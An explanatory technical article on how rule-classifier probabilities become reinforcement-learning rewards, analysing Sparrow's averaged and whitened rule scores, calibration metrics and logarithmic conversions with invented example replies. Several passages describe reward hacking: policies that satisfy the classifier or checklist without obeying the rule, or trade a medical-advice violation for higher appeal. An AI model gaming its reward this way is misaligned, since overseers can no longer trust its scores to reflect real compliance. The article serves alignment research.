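# Rule-violation probability as a reward signal: how classifier outputs become reinforcement learning rewards and penalties

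## How a written rule becomes a number that trains a model

Developers often want a language model to obey written rules, such as "make no threats", "give no legal advice" and "never pretend to be human". They can teach these rules with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring system gives each reply a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely. For a written rule, the scoring system is usually a second language model, here called a rule classifier. It takes the conversation and the rule and returns a probability that the reply broke the rule.

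Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained a dialogue agent called Sparrow this way at DeepMind, with 23 short rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used a related method at OpenAI to control how a chatbot refuses unsafe requests. Both groups had to decide what number the training algorithm should receive when the probability that a reply broke a rule is, say, 0.95. It could be −0.95, a logarithm, or a fixed value for any failure, and the choice changes what the model learns.

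The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The violation probability, *p*, is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is that a reply breaks a given rule. The compliance probability, *q*, is 1 − *p*.

### One rule and four replies

Under Sparrow's rule on medicine, the agent must not give medical advice and should suggest a doctor instead, but general questions about biology are allowed. The short form used here is "Do not offer medical advice." Suppose a user writes that her knee has been swollen since Sunday and asks what to do, and the policy produces four replies. The replies and their scores are invented for illustration.

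| Reply | Content | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suggests seeing a doctor and stops there | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| B | Explains in general terms why joints swell, then suggests a doctor | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | Remarks that rest and ice help most people with a swollen knee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | Names a painkiller and a daily dose | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For reply D, the classifier receives the conversation, the text of the rule and a question with two permitted answers, such as "Did the reply break the rule?" To train such a classifier, Glaese and colleagues paid people to try to make a dialogue agent break one rule at a time and then rate the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". They dropped the "unsure" ratings, merged the rest into two classes, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No". They had 1,168 ratings for the medical rule,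 of which 19% were violations.

Mu and colleagues prompted a grader model instead of fine-tuning it on rule labels. Their prompts included a few worked examples and told the model to output only "yes" or "no". They adjusted the prompts by hand against 518 replies they had labelled themselves. Mean accuracy on those labels rose from about 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

### Reading the probability from two tokens

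A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before it writes one, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get a probability, a developer looks at the position where the answer should begin, picks out the logits ℓ of "Yes" and "No", and ignores everything else:

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}})}}$$

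This is a softmax over two tokens. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) gives the formula for a classifier with the labels "U" for unsafe and "S" for safe. The second form shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 in favour of "Yes" gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

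Implementations differ in small ways. A model may spread its answer over "Yes", "yes" and " YES", so *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a safety classifier, adds up the probabilities of all such variants among the top-ranked tokens. For labels that span several tokens, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes multiplying the token probabilities and then rescaling across labels. Outside safety work, *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to a judge's "Yes" and "No" scores to train small models on mathematics problems, with an adjustable temperature and a cut-off below which the reward is zero.

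A classifier's written verdict carries much less information than the probability behind it. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) calls a sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of that probability. For reply C, a sampled verdict is a coin flip. Sampling many verdicts and counting them would recover the probability, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calculates that this takes, in the worst case, about 97 samples to get within 0.10 of the true value and 9,604 to get within 0.01. The token readout needs only a single pass through the network.

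However, the formula discards the probability of every other token, so a classifier that puts 0.95 on "Yes" and 0.05 on "No" gets the same *p* as one that puts 0.0019 on "Yes", 0.0001 on "No" and nearly everything on some third word. In the second case the model was about to write something else, so the 0.95 may mean very little. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how often this happens when a judge has to choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models did not start with a verdict token on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for a Llama and a Phi model. When a verdict was forced from the token probabilities on those Qwen3 pairs, it favored whichever response came first about nine times in ten. Renaming the options from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which one model started with a verdict token from 51% to 68%.

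These were small models (8 billion parameters at most) comparing pairs, and a yes-or-no question about a rule has no first option to default to. A similar bias towards "Yes" or "No" still seems possible. An easy precaution is to record the total probability the two words receive before rescaling. Fine-tuning on the two answers, as with Sparrow, should also help.

A different problem arises if the classifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, and the verdict token repeats it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this for a judge whose output format put a reasoning field ahead of the verdict field. A *p* of 0.99 read at that point reflects how firmly the verdict follows from the written reasoning, and gives little information about how doubtful the case was. Developers who want both reasoning and a usable probability have to get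 the probability another way, for instance by sampling several lines of reasoning, which adds the expense Roitman describes.

Papers differ on whether they report *p* or *q*, and some switch midway. Glaese and colleagues describe their classifier as estimating the probability of a violation, but the question they give it is whether Sparrow followed the rule, and their formula for choosing among candidate replies uses the probability that it did. Mu and colleagues use a grader that estimates whether a proposition is true of the reply, rather than reporting *p* or *q* directly. The proposition may describe something desirable (a short apology) or undesirable (judgmental language). Reading a score in the wrong direction would train a model to break its rules, so it is important to check whether a high value is good or bad. Everything below uses *p* and *q* as defined above.

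### From the probability to a change in the model

A function *f* then converts the probability *p* into a reward, *r* = *f*(*p*). We can follow what happens to *r* before specifying *f*.

The training algorithm nearly always subtracts a baseline from the reward, commonly the average reward of the replies to the same prompt. The result is the advantage, *A*. Four replies with rewards of 5, 3, 3 and 1 have an average of 3, so their advantages are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these advantages. Training does not encourage the two replies with a reward of 3, even though their reward is positive. For Sparrow, the baseline was instead a prediction of the reward, learned by a separate part of the network.

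The advantage then enters the policy-gradient loss. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, with θ standing for the policy's parameters and π for the probability the policy gives to the reply,

$$L(\theta) = -A \,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training changes θ in small steps that lower the loss. This makes the reply more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative, and the size of *A* sets how strong the effect is. Lambert gives the loss in this form in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it takes one line of code.

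The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in the simpler algorithms the same advantage multiplies every token. If reply D has four harmless sentences and then names the dose in the fifth, the penalty applies to all five. Lambert notes that algorithms that learn a separate value for each token can assign credit more precisely.

No gradient passes through the classifier. The reason is visible in the derivation. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible replies, of the reply's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on θ. Differentiating them, and using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

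$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

and a derivative of *r* appears nowhere. Subtracting the baseline turns *r* into *A* without altering the average direction of the step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, describe the reward in this formula as a "scalar weighting factor" and state the assumption behind it, which is that the reward does not itself depend on the policy's parameters. If it does, as when a model learns from its own numerical predictions, the gradient gains a second term, ∇*r*. Sparrow came close to this case, since the policy and the rule classifier shared the lower 64 of their 80 layers. But those layers stayed frozen, and so did the classifier's own upper layers, so the assumption held.

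The classifier could therefore be a neural network, a person or a lookup table, and the update would look the same. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that reward signals need not be differentiable. The policy also receives nothing from the classifier except the number. The update for reply D doesn't indicate which sentence broke the rule, or whether a milder wording would have passed. The policy can learn that only by producing a milder wording and receiving a different number. Any information about the reply in the classifier's internal state can reach the policy only through *p* and then *f*, which is why the choice of *f* matters.

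Most methods add a restraint. Pushed hard enough towards a reward, a policy may drift into strange text that scores well and reads badly, or find replies that please the classifier without obeying the rule (reward hacking). So the algorithm maximises expected reward minus gamma times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning:

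$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over replies from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every reply. If a reply is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its log ratio is log 10, or about 2.3. With Sparrow's weight of 0.2, this lowers the reply's reward by about 0.46.

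Gamma therefore sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given amount of drift, and its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best achievable policy as halving gamma. Clay and colleagues divide the reward by *c* and leave the divergence unscaled, so their *c* plays the role of gamma. (Textbooks also use γ for a discount on future rewards, but language-model training generally sets that discount to 1, so we can use the letter for the penalty weight here.) The objective has an exact solution, which the case for logarithmic conversions relies on. Lambert observes that many current methods for training reasoning models remove the divergence penalty entirely.

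### Calibration and ranking accuracy

A classifier's violation probabilities can be judged on calibration and on ranking accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 break the rule. Its ranking accuracy is how often it gives a violating reply a higher *p* than a compliant one, regardless of the exact values. Researchers use four standard measures, which do not all measure the same property.

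- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Lower is better.
- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between *p* and the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and compliance as 0. Lower is better.
- **Log-loss**, also called binary cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It has no upper limit: a *p* of 0.01 for a real violation costs 4.6, where the Brier score charges 0.98.
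- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn violating reply has a higher *p* than a randomly drawn compliant one, with half credit for ties. A coin flip gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

Suppose three classifiers score 100 replies, 19 of which break the medical rule, the same share as in Sparrow's ratings.

| Classifier | Scores given | ECE | Brier | Log-loss | AUROC |
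|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.19 for every reply | 0 | 0.154 | 0.486 | 0.50 |
| Squeezed | 0.6 for the 19 violations, 0.5 for the 81 others | 0.481 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 1.00 |
| Two groups | 0.70 for 20 replies (14 violations), 0.0625 for 80 (5 violations) | 0 | 0.089 | 0.309 | 0.83 |

The base-rate classifier is perfectly calibrated, because it scores every reply at 0.19 and exactly 19% of the replies break the rule. Its single bin therefore has no gap, and its ECE is zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this among ECE's faults. The policy would learn nothing about the rule from this classifier, because replies A and D would get the same *p*, and therefore the same reward under any conversion and an advantage of zero.

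The squeezed classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it always ranks a violation above a compliant reply. A policy trained on it would move in the right direction, though perhaps weakly, since the two scores differ by only 0.1. The base-rate classifier still does better on both Brier score and log-loss. Both measures combine calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes of the Brier score, and here calibration outweighs that ability. A developer who chose between the two on Brier score alone would pick the base-rate classifier, which gives every reply the same score and so provides no training signal.

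The squeezed classifier is also easier to fix than the constant one, because rescaling can spread out scores that are already ranked but can't create a ranking from identical scores. Its scores of 0.5 and 0.6 can be stretched towards 0 and 1, and Platt scaling is a standard way to fit such a stretch to labelled data. Any strictly increasing rescaling preserves the ranking and therefore the AUROC, a point *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes about temperature scaling.

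ECE depends on the choice of bins, and its exact form, which uses no bins, can change sharply when the scores barely change. If a classifier gives a score of 0.5 to two equally common replies, one that always breaks the rule and one that never does, its ECE is zero. If it instead scores the violating reply at 0.501 and the other at 0.499, its ECE rises to 0.499, although the classifier has improved. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a similar example to show that ECE is discontinuous. AUROC has a limitation that matters more for training. It usually pools replies to many different prompts, while the advantage often compares replies to one prompt. A classifier that has only learned to spot medical questions could score well on the pooled AUROC and still fail to separate reply B from reply D.

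### Four conversions and three disputes

The choice of *f* remains open, and the published methods fall into four families. The first uses the probability itself, averaged over the rules. The second takes the logarithm of *q* or its log-odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which penalizes a near-certain violation far more than a doubtful one. The third fits a weight to each probability so that the total reward ranks replies correctly. The fourth gives up the fine gradations and reduces the probability to a verdict, a multiplier on some other reward, or a constraint that training must satisfy. The choice among them depends on how much of the number is preserved when training algorithms rescale rewards, whether the probabilities must be calibrated or need only rank replies correctly, and whether the classifier stays reliable once the policy produces replies unlike those on which developers tested the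 classifier.

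## Using the probability itself, averaged over rules

The simplest conversion uses the probability unchanged. The reward for one rule is *q*, and the reward for a set of rules is the average of their *q* values. Sparrow is an early and fairly complete example, but its reward also includes a score for how much people would like the reply, and it rescales every score before adding them up. Both differences affect how much breaking a rule lowers the total reward.

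Glaese and colleagues wanted an agent that was helpful, correct and harmless, but those words are hard to apply to a transcript. When looking for harm, one rater may think of insults and another of bad medical advice. The researchers therefore broke good dialogue down into plain-language rules and asked raters about each rule separately. They argue that this makes raters' judgements more targeted and that a classifier learns more efficiently when it is given the rule being judged. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls the rules preliminary and presents the method as a way to enforce better rules that experts and affected groups might write.

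### One classifier for 23 rules

Sparrow has a single rule classifier. It reads the dialogue, then the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow followed it. "Yes" means compliance, and the reward uses the probability of that answer, *q*.

The training data were 14,576 dialogues in which people tried to make an agent break a rule, an average of about 630 per rule. The training loss is cross-entropy (log-loss), which pushes the predicted probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data. Violations are more common in adversarial dialogues than in ordinary ones, so the predicted probability of a violation may be too high for ordinary replies.

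Putting the dialogue first saves computation because the network can process it once and reuse the result for each of the 23 short endings. If the dialogue is 1,000 tokens long and each rule with its question takes 40, the network processes 1,920 tokens instead of 23,920. Reinforcement learning scores a very large number of replies, so this saving makes it practical to check every rule on every reply.

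Glaese and colleagues also compared this design with a general safety classifier that did not receive the specific rule. The rule-specific version did better across a range of model sizes and amounts of training data. This result supports asking about one rule at a time, but it doesn't show that averaging the answers is the right way to use them.

### The reward, term by term

For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, Sparrow's reward is

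$$r(x,y) = \tilde{s}(x,y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{q}_i(x,y) - a\,T(y) - b\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is malformed}]$$

The first term comes from a preference reward model, which Glaese and colleagues trained on people's choices between replies. Its score *s* estimates how much people would like the reply. The second term is the average over *n* rules. The last two terms are penalties, one proportional to the reply's length *T* in tokens and one for replies in an invalid format. The training objective also subtracts the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2.

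The tildes mark whitened scores. To whiten a score, the algorithm keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ and replaces the score by its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$\tilde{q}_i = \frac{q_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Some rescaling is necessary because the preference score, unlike a probability, has no natural unit. If preference scores typically varied by 10 points from reply to reply, a probability term, which can vary by at most 1, would hardly affect training. Rescaling is still common. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises each of three rewards separately for an image generator, so that none dominates because of its scale.

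### A different average for choosing replies

When Sparrow answers a user, it generates eight candidate replies, half of them with evidence from a web search, and picks the one with the highest score. This reranking score combines the same two models differently:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{e^{s(x,y)} + e^{\bar{s}}} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i(x,y)\Big)^{1/n}$$

The fraction turns the preference score into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for a reply of average appeal $\bar{s}$. The other factor is the geometric mean of the compliance probabilities. A geometric mean is much more sensitive to a single low value than an ordinary (arithmetic) one. Suppose a reply scores 0.98 on 22 rules and something else on the medical rule:

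| *q* on the medical rule | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (reply A) | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.50 (reply C) | 0.959 | 0.952 |
| 0.05 (reply D) | 0.940 | 0.861 |
| 0.001 | 0.937 | 0.726 |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when *q* falls from 0.05 to 0.001. The geometric mean falls by a further 0.135, and at *q* = 0 it is zero regardless of the probabilities for the other rules. Leaving whitening aside for now, Sparrow therefore treats a near-certain violation more severely when it chooses a reply than when it learns from one.

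With 23 rules, even the geometric mean penalizes a single likely violation only lightly, because each probability is raised to the power 1/23. Suppose reply A has average appeal and reply D, which names a painkiller and a dose, scores one point above average on appeal. Then A gets 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 and D gets 0.73 × 0.86 = 0.63, so D wins. D would lose only if its *q* fell below about 0.00016.

### What Sparrow achieved

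People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule after it was trained succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind says that the original dialogue model, the same base model guided only by a prompt, broke rules roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a news summary of the work, puts that baseline at 20%, or two and a half times as often.

This is a real improvement, but it isn't due to averaged probabilities alone. The 8% is for the full system, which includes reranking with the geometric mean. Glaese and colleagues also trained versions without search on the preference reward alone, the rule reward alone, and both together. The preference reward mainly made replies more appealing, the rule reward mainly made the agent harder to trick, and combining them improved both. The averaged rule term therefore did provide a usable signal. However, they didn't train the same agent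 with a different conversion, so we can't tell from the results whether another one would have worked better.

The gains were also uneven. Training and reranking did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. People seldom managed to provoke stereotypes, microaggressions or insults, so the classifier had fewer violations to learn from. Some violations also rarely come up when the agent generates its own practice dialogues, so training has few chances to penalise them. *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot* also reports that a measure of gender stereotyping, where zero is balanced, rose from 0.06 for the base model to 0.10 for Sparrow.

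Medical and legal advice had a different problem. Web searches on these topics often return convincing evidence, which raises a reply's preference score during reranking. The researchers' explanation fits the arithmetic above, in which reply D is moderately more appealing than reply A and beats it despite almost certainly breaking the rule. The medical rule had 1,168 ratings, nearly twice the average, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain its problem.

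### What one violation costs in an average

With *n* rules, each has a weight of 1/*n*. If the reward used the raw probabilities, a drop in *q* from 1 to 0 on one rule would lower the reward by 1 with a single rule, 0.2 with five and 0.043 with 23. Adding a rule reduces the weight of all the others, even if the new rule is irrelevant to the prompt. For example, a question about a swollen knee is unlikely to provoke a threat, but with 23 rules, the rule against threats still makes up 1/23 of the average.

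Whitening does not remove this effect, because Sparrow whitens the scores before averaging them. Each whitened rule score has a standard deviation of 1. If 23 such scores vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√23, or about 0.21, while the preference score's remains 1. The formula gives the two terms equal weight, but under this assumption the preference term varies almost five times as much.

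Overlapping rules get a larger share of the average. One hateful reply may break the rules on hate, insults and stereotypes together, so it counts three times, while bad medical advice counts once. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, explain that when correlated rewards are added, the variation they share counts once for each reward that carries it. They tried a stronger kind of whitening that also removes the correlations between rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve, and when two rewards were nearly identical, training drove down the one with the smaller weight. Merging near-duplicate rules before training looks safer.

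An average also lets good scores make up for bad ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical conversations, with a weighted sum of yes-or-no checklist verdicts as its reward. Training raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the same criteria so that every criterion in a group had to be met recovered about a third of the loss.

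Most of Sparrow's rules are prohibitions, so the parallel with checklists is loose. A policy can add content to satisfy a checklist item such as "mentions hydration", but a reply that already makes no threats can't score much higher on the rule against them. The policy therefore has less room to offset a medical violation by following other rules, and can do so more easily by raising its preference score. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with rewards such as correctness and length. When one objective is much easier than another, a model may concentrate on the easy one even if the developer has given the harder one more weight.

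### What whitening does to each rule

Whitening makes the effect of a drop in *q* depend on how much the rule's scores usually vary. A drop of 0.1 lowers the whitened score by 5 units where the standard deviation is 0.02, and by 0.33 units where it is 0.3. The same change in probability has fifteen times the effect under the first rule, for reasons unrelated to how serious either rule is.

An idealised case shows what drives this. Let the classifier give 0.98 to every compliant reply and 0.05 to every violation, and let *f* be the share of replies that break the rule. The standard deviation is then 0.93 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and a violation costs 0.93 divided by that, or

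$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

| Share of replies that break the rule | Standard deviation of *q* | Cost of a violation, in whitened units | Cost after averaging over 23 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 4.6 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 31.6 | 1.38 |

The 0.93 cancels out, so a classifier that gave 0.6 to compliant replies and 0.5 to violations would produce the same penalties. Whitening therefore corrects for a classifier that ranks replies well but uses too narrow a range. Whitening also increases the penalty as violations become rarer, which partly offsets the dilution from averaging and keeps some pressure on a policy that has nearly stopped breaking a rule.

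The values in the last column are still small compared with the preference score. A reply that people like one standard deviation more than average gains a full unit. Under these assumptions, a clear violation lowers the reward by more than that only when fewer than about one reply in 530 breaks the rule. At a violation rate of 20%, the policy gains by giving a dose whenever this makes the reply even slightly more popular, unless the preference model scores such replies lower. A developer could multiply the rule term by a larger weight, but would have to choose that weight. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards fit such weights to data.

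Classifier noise makes the rare-violation case more troublesome than the table suggests. If the policy almost never makes threats, nearly all the variation in that rule's score comes from small, noisy differences between harmless replies. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.02 means that a harmless reply scoring 0.94 instead of 0.99 loses 2.5 units, as much as a real violation of a rule that the policy breaks 20% of the time. The policy could break the medical rule and make up the whole loss with a meaningless improvement in its threat score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same argument about scores for replies to a single prompt, that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

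*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether rules should have equal influence. A criterion's gain is the average score of replies that meet it minus the average score of replies that do not. In a plain average over *K* criteria, each criterion's real influence is its gain divided by *K*. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gain in probability averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 across criteria, so equal weights gave very unequal influence. The researchers then used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, and the rankings got worse. The share of reply groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 74.6% to 71.7% on one dataset and, with a larger judge on another dataset, from 36.1% to 30.6%. A criterion with a small gain is often one the judge can hardly assess, and dividing by that gain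 magnifies the judge's errors.

The result is evidence against the idea that giving every rule the same scale is automatically fairer or more accurate. It doesn't transfer exactly to whitening, which divides by the standard deviation rather than the gain.

Another approach is to give unreliable rules less weight. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate replies under ten safety rules and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over many values. Ratings under high-entropy rules were less accurate at identifying the reply that people preferred; on one dataset the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96. Giving low-entropy rules more weight raised accuracy on a safety benchmark from 85.5% with a uniform average to 88.5%, and from 77.7% to 83.1% with a different base model. These results come from testing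 a reward model on pairs of replies, and no policy was trained with it.

Whitening can rank rules in the opposite order from the entropy formula. If one rule's ratings split evenly between 0 and 1, and another's spread evenly over ten levels from 0 to 1, whitening gives the second rule over 50% more weight because its standard deviation is smaller (0.32 against 0.5). The entropy formula, at its default setting, gives the second rule less than half the weight of the first. If Li and colleagues are right about which kind of rule to trust, whitening favours the wrong one here.

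### The case for a bounded signal

Without whitening, the average always lies between 0 and 1, so a single misjudged reply can do only limited damage. If the classifier wrongly gives a harmless reply a *q* of 0.0001 on one of 23 rules, the reply loses about 0.04. Developers need no extra data to fit the average. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average equals the expected share of rules that the reply obeys, so the policy maximises a quantity that people can readily interpret. On reply C, a sampled verdict would give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Using the probability gives 0.5 every time, which is the same reward on average without the random variation.

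The same conversion appears outside safety work. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a judge model to decide whether an answer is correct and offers two rewards. One is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The other is the probability of the token "1" when the verdict is 1, and one minus the probability of the token "0" when the verdict is 0, so a confidently rejected answer gets a reward near 0. Both rewards stay between 0 and 1, so a developer can switch between them without rescaling anything else.

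Whitening removes part of this protection in Sparrow. A raw *q* can change by at most 1, but a whitened *q* can change by up to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of *q*. If σ is 0.02, that is 50 units. Even after averaging over 23 rules, the misjudged harmless reply could then lose about 2.2 units, more than it would lose by being two standard deviations less popular.

Fan and colleagues provide some evidence that bounding the reward helps in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria per prompt, using a 27-billion-parameter judge. The untrained model scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark. Training on the average log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, raised this to 45.8, and training on the average probability raised it to 48.5. The best result, 52.2, came from log-odds clipped to a range recalculated for each group of replies. The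 comparison is fair because all three versions used the same judge and training settings, but the criteria concerned writing quality, and results may differ for safety rules.

The clipped version's lead points to the main weakness of the plain probability, which is that judges are often very confident. In the same experiments, between 57% and 94% of the probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02, depending on the judge and dataset, so averaging them is close to counting the passed criteria. When the yes-or-no verdicts put two replies in the wrong order, averaging the probabilities corrected at most 15% of the pairs. When two replies both clearly break a rule, the reward is only slightly higher for the less flagrant one. Raising *q* from 0.001 to 0.02 multiplies the chance of compliance by twenty but adds less than 0.001 to a reward averaged over 23 rules.

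## Using the logarithm or the log-odds of compliance

The logarithm separates flagrant violations from milder ones much better than the plain probability. Raising *q* from 0.001 to 0.02 adds about 3 to log *q*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The log-odds are almost equal to the logarithm for near-certain violations, but they also spread out the replies that very probably comply.

| *q* | log *q* | Log-odds |
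|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | −9.21 |
| 0.05 (reply D) | −3.00 | −2.94 |
| 0.50 (reply C) | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 (reply B) | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.98 (reply A) | −0.02 | 3.89 |
| 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 9.21 |

The log-odds equal log *q* − log *p*, so they add a bonus of −log *p* to the logarithm. This bonus grows without limit as the classifier becomes surer that a reply complies. The choice between the two conversions depends mostly on whether the policy should receive that bonus.

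### The best policy under a KL penalty

The main argument for the logarithm starts from the KL-penalised objective. For one prompt *x*, and with the divergence written out, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \gamma \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model's replies according to their rewards:

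$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}$$

Here *Z* is the sum of all the reweighted probabilities, so that dividing by it makes them add up to 1. Solving this definition for *r* gives *r* = γ log(π*/π_ref) + γ log *Z*. If we put that into the objective, π_ref cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \gamma \log Z(x) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change *Z*, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

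*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) already stated this form of the best policy. The case for the logarithm relies on the interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that training approximates a Bayesian update. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the same proof and notes that the result was known in earlier work on control as inference.

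The formula describes the best policy, but a real training run may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy's reward by sampling many texts from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, their trained policy still had a clearly lower reward than this estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap.

### Conditioning on compliance

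Suppose the reward is log *q* and γ is 1. Then *e* raised to the reward is just *q*, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; q(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; q(x,y')}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the probability that the reference model writes *y* and that *y* complies. The denominator is the probability that a random reply from the reference model complies. The best policy is therefore the reference model conditioned on compliance. Korbak and colleagues use nearly this example in their appendix, with a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. A developer could sample from the same distribution without training by drawing a reply from the reference model, keeping it with probability *q*, and drawing again if it is rejected.

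A reward of *q* has no such reading. It multiplies each reply's starting probability by *e* to the power *q*, which lies between 1 and 2.72, so at γ = 1 a certain violation ends up only 2.72 times less likely relative to a certainly compliant reply. Suppose the starting policy gives the four replies about the swollen knee with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The best policies at γ = 1 are then:

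| Reply | Starting policy | Reward *q* | Reward log *q* | Reward log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (see a doctor, nothing else) | 10% | 15.9% | 21.9% | 69.8% |
| B (explains swelling, then doctor) | 20% | 29.4% | 40.2% | 25.6% |
| C (rest and ice help most people) | 30% | 29.6% | 33.5% | 4.3% |
| D (names a drug and a dose) | 40% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Using the plain probability as the reward leaves reply D at 25%, while using its logarithm cuts D to 4.5%. The logarithm also keeps the ratio of B to A close to its starting value, because both replies are likely to comply. Using the log-odds reverses that ratio and makes the curt reply A the usual answer.

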